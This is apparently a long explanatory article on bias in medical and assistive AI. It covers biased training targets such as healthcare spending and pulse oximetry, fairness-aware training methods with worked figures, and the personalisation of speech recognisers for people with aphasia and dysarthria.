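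They also report a larger effect from a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model in use would have to predict, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

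Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million insured patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer's team, it kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted spending. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

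This is strong evidence that a bad target caused most of the gap and that a developer can remove most of it without new statistical techniques. However, some of the improvement was to be expected, because the new target included a measure of health and the team also used health to judge bias. The result also concerns only scores, so it doesn't show whether Black patients would have been healthier under the new score. That depends on how much the programme helps the people it enrols.

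### What the industry did next

The paper did not name the product, but newspapers soon identified it as one sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the largest US health insurers and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings. The society had itself evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that the researchers offered other developers free help in removing bias.

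Progress was slow. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers were still presenting their cost-prediction software as a measure of "health risks" or "health needs". He added that the problem was wider than race, because spending also understates the needs of poorer, rural and less educated patients. He returned to the question in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a June podcast episode about the industry's progress since the original study.

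In his testimony, Obermeyer asked public insurance programmes such as Medicare to pay only for algorithms whose developers state exactly what the output predicts. He also called for testing that output on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. Such a test needs only the algorithm's predictions, so developers would not have to reveal trade secrets. Obermeyer has some stake in the idea because he co-founded a company that offers this kind of testing, although it does so free of charge with charitable funding.

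### When the instrument is wrong

The spending records in Obermeyer's study were accurate, and the mistake was to treat them as a measure of illness. In other cases the measurement itself is wrong. A pulse oximeter, a clip that goes on a patient's finger, shines red and infrared light through the skin. It uses the light that gets through to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light, so a device calibrated mostly on light-skinned volunteers may read too high on dark skin.

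Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of oxygen in arterial blood taken within ten minutes. They counted how often the true saturation was dangerously low (below 88%) when the oximeter showed a seemingly safe 92 to 96%. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of such readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive-care records from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. A roughly threefold difference in two separate datasets is hard to attribute to chance. The study used patients' recorded race, a rough stand-in for skin colour, and covered only people ill enough to need arterial samples.

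These readings are common in hospital records, and a developer may use them as an input, for example in a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. A developer may also build the label from them, which is worse because a model that repeats their errors will be scored as correct. Suppose every patient with a reading of 92% or more is labelled "adequate oxygen". By the Michigan figures, among readings between 92 and 96%, that label would be wrong, and the patient's oxygen dangerously low, for 117 of every 1,000 readings from Black patients and 36 of every 1,000 from White patients.

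An error in an input does less damage if the label is accurate. When the labels come from blood samples, a model with enough other information about a patient can learn that an oximeter reading of 94% is not always reassuring. It can't learn this if the labels come from the oximeter too, because nothing in the data would show that the reading was wrong.

Pulse oximeter readings also affect treatment, which models later learn from. In *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry*, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied Covid-19 patients whose oxygen had probably fallen low enough to qualify them for treatment. Hospitals recognised that these patients qualified at a 29% lower rate when they were Black than when they were White. A model trained on those records would learn that Black patients needed the treatment less often or later.

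The FDA warned of the problem in February 2021. Its 2013 guidance had asked manufacturers to test oximeters on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that would raise the minimum to 150 people, spread across the range of skin tones. Better devices will improve future records, but they cannot correct the millions of readings that hospitals have already stored and developers still train on.

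### Asking the patient

Expert judgement can also leave something out. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed it in the 1950s on mostly white British patients. Black patients report more knee pain than others with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grade may miss damage that causes pain.

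A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not decide between these explanations, because it would miss whatever the radiologists missed. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, therefore changed the label. Using knee X-rays from about 4,000 people, they trained a neural network to predict how much pain each patient reported in that knee. They then asked how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could account for:

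share of the gap explained = 1 − (gap among patients with equal severity / overall gap)

The radiologists' grades explained 9% of the gap and the network's scores explained 43%. If Black patients' pain were 10 points worse on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same network score. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. This matters for treatment because doctors consider the severity of arthritis when deciding whom to refer for a knee replacement.

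Pierson and colleagues found that the network's advantage also depended on the racial and economic diversity of its training images, which supports the argument for better data as well as better labels. However, the network does not identify the damage it is responding to. If it used signs of patients' race or poverty in the X-rays as a shortcut to predict more pain, the 43% would overstate how much of the pain comes from the knee.

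### Labels taken from radiology reports

Researchers could ask roughly 4,000 people about their knees, but the large chest X-ray collections contain hundreds of thousands of images, so most of their labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) describe one such program in *CheXpert*. It searches each report for phrases that name any of 14 observations, such as "pneumonia" or "fracture". It then marks each mention as affirmed, denied or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per observation.

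Software of this kind handles "no evidence of pneumonia" well but has more trouble with "cannot exclude early pneumonia", and it can extract nothing specific from "unchanged since yesterday". Developers often treat a finding as absent if the report does not mention it, so a patient with pneumonia whose report reads "unchanged" may be labeled healthy in the training data. That risk is highest for patients who have many X-rays in a row, such as those in intensive care.

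In *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner checked labels in the ChestX-ray14 dataset against the images. Labels marking a disease as present were correct less often than stated in the dataset's documentation, mostly by 10 to 30%.

Santomartino, Zech and colleagues (2024) tested several tools for labelling chest X-ray reports and found more errors in the reports of older patients. Such uneven errors are one possible reason why chest X-ray models miss more illness in some groups than in others. Even perfect labelling software would miss any disease the radiologist overlooked, because it works only from the radiologist's report.

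### Why a better target is hard to find

Developers chose spending as a label because insurers record it for everyone, in dollars. Better labels and measurements are often missing from the data or expensive to collect. Arterial samples are painful, so doctors take them only from very ill patients. Biopsy results exist only for people whose doctors suspected disease. Paying several specialists to relabel images is feasible for a few thousand images but very costly for a few hundred thousand.

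A better target may also have a milder form of the same bias. The number of chronic conditions on record depends on diagnosis, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed. If nobody has found Beth's kidney disease, she scores three and Alice scores four. Laboratory results are less affected, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests. Pain scores depend on how willing people are to report pain. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure, and that developers may face a confusing range of labels.

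When a hospital chooses patients for a care programme, it wants to predict how much the programme would help each one. Even a perfect measure of illness would not be enough for this. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, but some may be too ill for extra appointments to help, while the programme might prevent a heart attack in a less sick patient. Records don't contain the benefit to each patient, because they show what happened either with the programme or without it, but not both. Estimating the benefit requires a trial, or strong assumptions about why some patients enrolled and others did not.

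These problems don't justify keeping a target that is known to be bad. A developer can train models on several imperfect targets, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and check whether the models select different people. If they do, someone has to decide which kind of need the programme is meant to meet. Independent testing of the kind Obermeyer proposes cannot show which need to choose, and it can miss label bias altogether if the hospitals that supply the test data also spent less on some patients or missed their diagnoses.

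## The case for changing the training method

A dataset with accurate labels can still include too few people from some groups. Rebocho and colleagues note that skewed health datasets are often the only ones developers have. In *Test-fairness deep learning with influence score*, Wu, Shih and colleagues (2026) argue that balancing the population in a dataset is hard in practice, partly because hospitals rarely share patient records. They propose correcting the model instead.

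Researchers have proposed ways to protect small groups before, during and after training. Most of them require the developer to know which group each training patient belongs to, and all of them assume the labels are correct.

### Making small groups count for more

Resampling and reweighting change how much each example counts without changing the training algorithm. Resampling repeats examples from small groups and can also drop some from large ones. Reweighting leaves the dataset unchanged and multiplies each example's loss by a number that is larger for small groups.

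This may not be enough if a diagnosis is rare within the group. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 skin images show cancer, but only 6 of the 100 images of young women do. A model could be right about 94% of the young women by calling all their lesions benign. One remedy is to balance every combination of group and diagnosis:

target number = all images × group's share of images × diagnosis's share of images

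For young women with cancer, the target is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 25. The developer copies the 6 images until there are 25, and cuts the 94 benign ones to 75. But cancer now looks equally common in every group, so a model trained on this data will overstate young women's risk. The developer has to recalibrate the model before doctors can read its scores as probabilities.

Rocha and Krohling (2026), in *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, tested this kind of balancing on three skin-lesion datasets: PAD-UFES-20 from Brazil, HIBA from Buenos Aires and MIDAS from two US centres. In their system, one network estimates the probability of cancer from the image, and a smaller classifier combines that estimate with clinical data such as age. Balancing had little effect when the classifier was a neural network. The difference in sensitivity between the sexes rose from 0.083 to 0.098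 in PAD-UFES-20 and fell from 0.137 to 0.123 in HIBA. But the balancing acted only on the classifier, so it could not change what the image network had learned.

### GroupDRO

Fixed weights assume that the developer knows in advance how much help each group needs. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, adjusts the weights as training proceeds. Its goal is the max-min standard restated for losses:

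min over *θ* [ max over groups *g* of L(*g*, *θ*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights and L for its average loss on a group. The goal of training is to make the highest group loss as low as possible.

The algorithm gives each group a weight *q*, and the weights add up to 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the update, in which η is a step size that the developer chooses:

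new *q* = old *q* × exp(η × group's loss), divided by the sum over all groups

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, group A has a loss of 0.2, group B has a loss of 0.8, and η is 1.

| | Old weight | Loss | Old weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.611 | 0.35 |
| Group B | 0.50 | 0.8 | 1.113 | 0.65 |

The model then takes a training step in which B's loss counts almost twice as much as A's. If the losses stayed the same, another round would raise B's weight to 0.77. Once B's loss falls below A's, the weights start to move back. The full algorithm picks one group at random at each step and updates only that group's weight before rescaling all the weights.

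*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which introduced this algorithm, proves that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps if the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped. This proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss functions are not convex. A large network can also memorise its training examples, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves no group with a clearly higher loss for the algorithm to prioritise. The paper therefore stresses regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data.

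Very small groups cause another problem, because a loss measured on a few patients is unreliable. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) replaces each training example with a nearby version on which the current model does worse, and calculates the group losses from those versions. This guards against the model appearing to work well for a group only because that group's few examples are easy, but it requires an extra search for every example.

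### Adversarial training

A model may treat groups differently because its internal features, the numbers it calculates from an image, carry information about the patient's group. Adversarial training tries to remove that information. It adds a second network, the adversary, and each training step then has four parts:

1. The main network turns an X-ray into features.
2. One output layer uses the features to predict the disease.
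3. The adversary uses the same features to predict the patient's group, and adjusts its own weights to get better at this.
4. The main network adjusts its weights to predict the disease better and to make the adversary's predictions worse.

In effect, the main network minimises:

disease loss − λ × adversary's loss

The developer chooses λ. If it is too small, the group remains easy to read from the features. If it is too large, training may also remove features that help with diagnosis.

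Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) tried this on pneumonia in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, using a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. Men made up 57% of the training set. The adversary predicted the patient's sex, and λ rose from 0 to 0.45 over the first ten passes through the data. They also tried balanced sampling, in which every small batch of training images contained equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia. They tested each version on 1,000 X-rays, which included 250 patients with pneumonia and 250 without it for each sex.

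| Training method | AUROC gap (men minus women) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.045 | 0.002 to 0.091 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.027 | −0.018 to 0.073 |
| Adversary | 0.003 | −0.044 to 0.049 |
| Both | 0.026 | −0.018 to 0.069 |

The intervals overlap too much to support Haupt and colleagues' conclusion that the adversary accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. Oddly, adding balanced sampling to the adversary brought the gap back to 0.026, which may well be due to chance.

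For the combined method, they also counted errors at a fixed threshold:

| | Ordinary training | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonias found in men (of 250) | 205 | 215 |
| Pneumonias found in women (of 250) | 200 | 201 |
| False alarms in men (of 250) | 55 | 63 |
| False alarms in women (of 250) | 73 | 69 |

The AUROC gap alone does not show how sensitivity and false alarms changed for each sex. The combined model found more pneumonias in both sexes, but the sensitivity gap widened from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points. A hospital that wanted equal sensitivity would reject the model, while one that used the max-min standard would slightly prefer it. The gap in false alarms shrank from 18 patients to 6, but two-thirds of that reduction came from extra false alarms among men.

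Rocha and Krohling also had mixed results with an adversary. The difference in sensitivity between the sexes fell from 0.137 to 0.093 in HIBA but rose from 0.053 to 0.087 in MIDAS. Even a clear success at one hospital may not carry over to others. Mehda and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues in which removing demographic shortcuts could make a model worse on new populations.

### Fairness penalties and FairCLIP

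A developer can also write the group gap directly into the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = diagnostic loss + λ × difference between groups

When λ is 0, this is ordinary training. When λ is very large, training can produce a model that gives every patient the same score, which treats the groups equally but makes the scores useless. Penalties vary mainly in which difference between groups they measure.

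Luo and colleagues introduced FairCLIP in 2024 as a training penalty for models that pair images with text. These models usually follow a design called CLIP, in which one network turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a text. Training makes each image's numbers more similar to those of its own text and less similar to those of other texts. To diagnose glaucoma, for example, the model compares the image's numbers with those of a sentence describing glaucoma and a sentence describing a healthy eye, and picks the closer match.

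If images and texts match less closely for one group, the model is likely to be less reliable for that group. FairCLIP therefore collects the similarity scores of all the matched pairs in a batch and compares them with the scores for each group:

total loss = CLIP loss + λ × sum over groups of distance(all scores, group's scores)

It uses the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the average amount that the scores in one set would have to move to match those in the other. If the batch has scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a group has scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, each score has to move by 0.2, so the distance is about 0.2. Training can shrink the distance by raising the group's scores or by lowering everyone else's, and only the CLIP loss favours raising the group's scores.

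Mehda and colleagues list two weaknesses of FairCLIP and similar methods. The methods often need group labels, and their results are sensitive to tuning. FairCLIP also handles only one attribute at a time, such as race or sex. A model could therefore score equally well for men and women, and for Black and White patients, but badly for Black women.

### A framework said to cost no accuracy

*New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (Yesil Science, August 2026) reported on CMAC-MMD, a training framework that had narrowed gaps in missed diagnoses without losing accuracy. The framework had just appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. The reported results match those in the preprint *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025).

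CMAC-MMD is also a penalty for CLIP models, but it compares combinations of attributes, such as women over 60. For each image it calculates a margin:

margin = similarity to the correct text − highest similarity to a wrong text

A large positive margin means a clear and correct match, a margin near zero means a borderline one, and a negative margin means an error. The penalty then compares the margins of every pair of groups, A and B, with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

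MMD² = average *k* within A + average *k* within B − 2 × average *k* between A and B

Here *k* is close to 1 for two similar margins and close to 0 for two very different ones. The result is zero when the two groups have the same distribution of margins, so the penalty also detects a group with a normal average but many borderline cases.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on HAM10000, the skin-lesion collection, and divided patients into six groups by age and sex. They measured the largest difference in sensitivity between any two groups.

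| Training method | AUROC | Largest sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| GroupDRO | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Adversary | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Resampling | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Adversary, conditional version | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| CMAC-MMD | 0.97 | 0.26 |

CMAC-MMD performed best, but plain reweighting did almost as well and is much simpler. GroupDRO barely helped. For women aged 40 or under, the group for which ordinary training did worst, GroupDRO's AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.84 for ordinary training.

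The best evidence for CMAC-MMD comes from BCN20000, a separate collection of about 12,000 skin images. The gap there was 0.15 with CMAC-MMD and 0.23 with ordinary training, and the AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.77 did not differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on eye photographs for glaucoma, with eight groups by age, sex and race. By their figures, the gap fell from 0.41 to 0.31, and AUROC did not change significantly (0.71 to 0.72). Two versions of FairCLIP reached an AUROC of only 0.67, with gaps of 0.43 and 0.66, though developers of a rival method have little reason to tune FairCLIP well.

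The improvement looks smaller when calculated from the paper's case counts. On the HAM10000 test images, the model missed 5 of 13 cancers in the youngest women and 6 of 55 in women aged 41 to 60 after ordinary training. That gap in sensitivity, 0.28, was the widest among the six groups. With CMAC-MMD, the widest gap was 0.20, between the youngest men (2 of 8 missed) and women aged 41 to 60 (3 of 55). The gap fell by about 0.08, rather than the headline figure of 0.24. The youngest men had only eight cancers, so one more or one fewer miss would change their sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points.

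For glaucoma, the counts show that CMAC-MMD did not narrow the widest gap, which was 0.30 with ordinary training and 0.32 with CMAC-MMD. Both times, the gap was between White women aged 60 or under and non-White men over 60. With CMAC-MMD, the model still missed 521 of the 721 glaucoma cases, including 34 of the 37 among White women aged 60 or under. With ordinary training, it missed 549 of the 721.

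The claim that the method does not reduce accuracy is reasonably well supported, and the method found somewhat more disease (18 more skin cancers and 28 more glaucoma cases). The evidence that it closes gaps between groups is much weaker. The skin experiments also compared groups only by age and sex, so they do not show whether the method helps patients with dark skin.

### Repairing a finished model

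Developers can also train a model in the ordinary way and correct it afterwards. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) starts from the finding that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the right features too. A standard test uses bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. An ordinary network learns features of both the bird and the background, but its last layer, which combines the features into an answer, gives the background too much weight.

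Last-layer retraining replaces only the last layer of the model. The developer chooses a small set of new images in which the background no longer predicts the type of bird, passes them through the other layers, which stay fixed, and fits a new last layer to the resulting features. For large image models, this took minutes on a single graphics processor. In a hospital, the small set might consist of equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each group.

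The main obstacle is obtaining that set. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the method needs data balanced by group and free of the shortcut, which a hospital with few patients from a group lacks. The last layer may also lack the useful features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, and that retraining on features from all the layers improved results for the worst-performing group.

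Wu and colleagues remove features instead of reweighting them. They train an extra model to predict which of two skin-lesion collections an image came from, one gathered mainly in South Korea and the other a widely used public benchmark. They then switch off the features most useful for that prediction. They report a smaller difference in sensitivity between the collections, with little loss of performance. The method needs no record of each patient's race. However, the collections may differ in cameras and in the mix of diseases as well as in patients, so a smaller difference between them does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between ethnic groups.

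### Separate thresholds

The simplest repair changes only the threshold at which a score counts as positive. Suppose a model flags everyone with a score of at least 50%, and finds 90% of the sick patients in group A but only 75% of those in group B. Lowering the threshold for group B to 35% might allow the model to find 90% of its sick patients too, but would also flag more of its healthy patients.

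Rocha and Krohling tested a more general version that adjusts each group's predictions after training, but only as much as needed for the model to flag about the same share of each group. The table shows the neural-network classifier's results before and after the adjustment.

| Collection and groups | Balanced accuracy | Difference in share flagged | Difference in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
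| PAD-UFES-20, sex | 0.837 → 0.818 | 0.095 → 0.002 | 0.083 → 0.026 |
| PAD-UFES-20, skin type | 0.837 → 0.818 | 0.109 → 0.058 | 0.195 → 0.084 |
| HIBA, sex | 0.839 → 0.792 | 0.163 → 0.005 | 0.137 → 0.086 |
| MIDAS, sex | 0.689 → 0.693 | 0.132 → 0.007 | 0.053 → 0.085 |

In PAD-UFES-20, the adjustment more than halved the sensitivity gap between lighter and darker skin types but lowered balanced accuracy by about two points. In MIDAS, it made the model flag men and women almost equally often but widened the gap in sensitivity. Flagging equal shares is a questionable goal in medicine, because a good model should flag more men if a cancer is more common in men.

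Rocha and Krohling ranked 24 combinations of corrections and classifiers on each collection, and the top-ranked combination always included this adjustment, alone or with balancing. However, two of their four fairness measures compare the shares flagged, which the adjustment equalises, so the ranking favours it.

### What each method needs

| Method | Group labels for training | Tuning | Extra computing | Patient's group when in use |
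|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling or reweighting | Yes | Little | Little | No |
| GroupDRO | Yes | Step size and regularisation | Little | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Strength of the adversary | A second network | No |
| FairCLIP or CMAC-MMD | Yes | Strength of the penalty | Moderate | No |
| Last-layer retraining | Only for a small balanced set | Little | Minutes | No |
| Separate thresholds | Only for the data used to set them | One threshold per group | Almost none | Yes |

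Computing power is rarely the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on two consumer graphics cards. Tuning can take more work. Rocha and Krohling ran 2,000 trials to choose settings for their full combination of methods. A developer who tunes on a validation set with only a few cancers in the smallest group may choose settings that worked by luck. This may be one reason the MEDFAIR benchmark found little improvement over ordinary training.

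Separate thresholds are the cheapest option, but the hospital has to know each patient's group and use it as an input. In the United States, that brings the tool under the federal rule on decision tools that use race, sex or age. Two patients with identical scores may also receive different advice, which the hospital would have to justify to both.

The other methods avoid this, but someone still has to define the groups before training. Three attributes with two values each already make eight groups, and finer groups contain fewer patients. To keep the groups large enough to analyse, Zhang and colleagues put all the glaucoma patients who were not White into one category, so their penalty could not detect a gap between Black and Asian patients. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Relational Prompts for Intersectional Fairness in Medical VLMs*, argue that broadly aligning distributions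 falls short for patients who belong to several groups at once.

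## The case for adapting speech and image tools to disabled users

A method that protects a group works best when its members need similar corrections, but people with impaired speech often need different ones. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) ran Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, on recordings of 124 people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and stroke. Whisper got fewer than 5% of the characters wrong for 37 of them and at least 30% wrong for 26.

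Some researchers want to fit the model to the individual. The user records some speech or photographs some belongings, and a developer adapts an existing model to those examples. Under-representation is part of the problem, but on this view other people's recordings can give only limited help, because the next user may not sound like any of those people.

### Whose speech recognisers get wrong

In the best-known test of unequal speech recognition, Stanford researchers in 2020 ran five recognisers on 19.8 hours of speech from Black and white Americans, matched by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, the software got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of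 the white speakers'. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to how the software processes sound.

Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it hard to find or produce words. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial speech recognition services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. Every service's word error rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. The average rate was 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia. It reached 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe type. The transcripts date from October 2023, and Google, for one, has released two newer models since.

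Mei and colleagues also asked people with aphasia what a correct transcript would look like. All six who answered preferred one without fillers, word fragments and repetitions, because it came closest to what they had meant to say. The choice of transcript style can change which service looks best. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service on aphasic speech when the researchers cleaned up the transcripts only lightly, but significantly worse when they cleaned them up the way the users preferred.

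Dysarthria is slurred or faint speech caused by weak muscle control, and its effects on speech recognition vary widely. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper has a word error rate of 23.64% on a large American collection of impaired speech, but got no words right for the Czech teenager the paper is about.

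### Text that nobody spoke

An average error rate can hide a more troubling failure, in which a speech tool adds whole phrases that the person never said. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, looked for such phrases in Whisper's transcripts of interviews with people with and without aphasia. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, and ran them through Whisper in April and again in May 2023. Because invented text tended to differ between runs, they searched for segments whose two transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the person had spoken, then checked these by hand.

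Invented text appeared in 1.7% of Whisper's transcripts of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. This is probably an undercount, because the search missed any invention that appeared in both transcripts of a segment. About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. When one man recalled telling his wife that nothing was wrong with him, Whisper added a remark that someone had "quite a handicap". In a medical record, a sentence like that could mislead the next doctor.

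Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses trigger the invented text. Stretches without speech made up 41% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 15% of the others. But pauses probably explain only part of the difference. In the team's statistical model, that much extra silence would raise the odds of invented text by about 28%. Aphasia was still linked to higher odds after the model accounted for pauses, though the evidence for this was weaker.

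Updates to Whisper seem to have helped. In December 2023, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments where it had done so before, and nine of those 12 came from people with aphasia. Five competing services invented nothing comparable on the 187 segments, but the comparison favours them because the team had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which presents a modified version of Whisper, reports no harmful inventions on the same recordings, although the model got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

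The problem remains when a recording contains no speech and the transcript should be empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3, the version used in most of the studies below, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88% on another set in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). They cut it to 27.33% by shifting the model's internal features while it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. None of these fixes needs recordings from the user, so developers can make them for everyone at once.

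### How to adapt a recogniser to one person

Adapting a recogniser to an individual's voice usually takes five steps:

1. The user reads sentences aloud into a phone or computer. The text of each sentence serves as the label, so nobody has to transcribe the recording.
2. The developer keeps some recordings for testing. These should contain sentences that do not appear in the training recordings.
3. The developer picks a base model, such as Whisper, and may first fine-tune it on ordinary speech in the user's language.
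4. The model transcribes the training recordings, and the training software adjusts its weights to make the correct text more likely. It goes through the whole set several times.
5. The user tries the result, and any corrections can become new training data.

The second step matters because repeated sentences make the model look more accurate than it is on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues found a character error rate (the word error rate formula applied to characters) of 0.75% when people repeated sentences from their own training recordings, and 5.02% when people in the training data said something new.

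In the fourth step, the developer can adjust all the weights or train an adapter. The usual adapter is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A recogniser stores its weights in large tables called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

adapted matrix = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it contains about 1.6 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 40,960, or 2.5% as many.

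In *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR*, Muller, Tóth and Roberts (2026) compared the options for a Hungarian man with severe dysarthria after a stroke. They had 33 minutes of his speech for training and started from a version of Whisper they had fine-tuned on Hungarian. Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into text.

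| What training changes | Character error rate | Size of the user's file |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.5% | None |
| Adapter in the decoder | 24.2% | 42 MB |
| Adapter in the encoder and decoder | 13.9% | 63 MB |
| Larger adapter in both | 12.1% | 115 MB |
| All weights | 11.4% | 3,087 MB |

Adapting only the decoder helped little, presumably because the man makes unusual speech sounds but uses ordinary Hungarian. Giaimis, Katkov and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice*, using 22 minutes of recordings of an Italian woman with a disordered voice. Adapters in the decoder alone worsened three of the four Whisper models they tried. Adapters in both the encoder and decoder improved all four, and lowered the largest model's word error rate from 12.2% to 10.4%.

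Adjusting all the weights was the most accurate option for the Hungarian speaker, but it requires the developer to store a complete copy of the model for every user. For 10,000 users, the copies would take up about 31 terabytes, while the 63 MB adapters would take up about 0.6 terabytes. The larger adapter looks like the better choice for a service with many users, since its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower.

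The choice of base model also matters. On the same man's recordings, an adapter raised the character error rate of Nvidia's Parakeet recogniser from 51% to 69%. Another Nvidia model began repeating phrases endlessly, and its error rate rose to 191%. Muller and colleagues suspect that these models' earlier training was too narrow, though they tried only simple adapters.

### Three speakers and their recognisers

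*Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes work with a German speaker whose dysarthria came from a viral brain disease. The speaker read 92 hours of fairy tales aloud at home. The team adjusted all of Whisper's weights and put the adapted model in a phone app, which shows what the speaker has said and can read it out in a synthetic voice. The speaker could correct the text in the app, and this produced another 8.8 hours of recordings from everyday use. The table shows word error rates.

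| Speech used for training | Read sentences | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All read speech (89.8 hours) | – | 7.8% |
| All read speech and corrections (98.6 hours) | 9.7% | – |

The first 1.4 hours of recordings brought most of the improvement. For read sentences, increasing the recordings from 22.5 to 98.6 hours lowered the error rate by only one percentage point. The extra recordings helped far more in everyday use, where a model that got 15.8% of words wrong in a fairy tale got 38% wrong. The 7.8% error rate may be somewhat too low, because the speaker made those reference transcripts by correcting the app's own output, and any small mistake left in would count as correct. Adapters produced 15 to 39% more errors than full fine-tuning on the same recordings, a larger difference than for the Hungarian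 speaker.

The Czech teenager in Nadrchal and colleagues' study is a harder case. A spinal injury left the speaker with severe dysarthria, paralysis in all four limbs and a permanent opening in the windpipe. Reading sentences aloud for hours gave the speaker "a sense of futility", so the researchers used a language model to write dialogues about the speaker's interests. A synthetic voice played one character, and the speaker repeated the other's lines in the gaps. The dialogue sessions yielded 420 words on average, compared with 230 for reading sessions.

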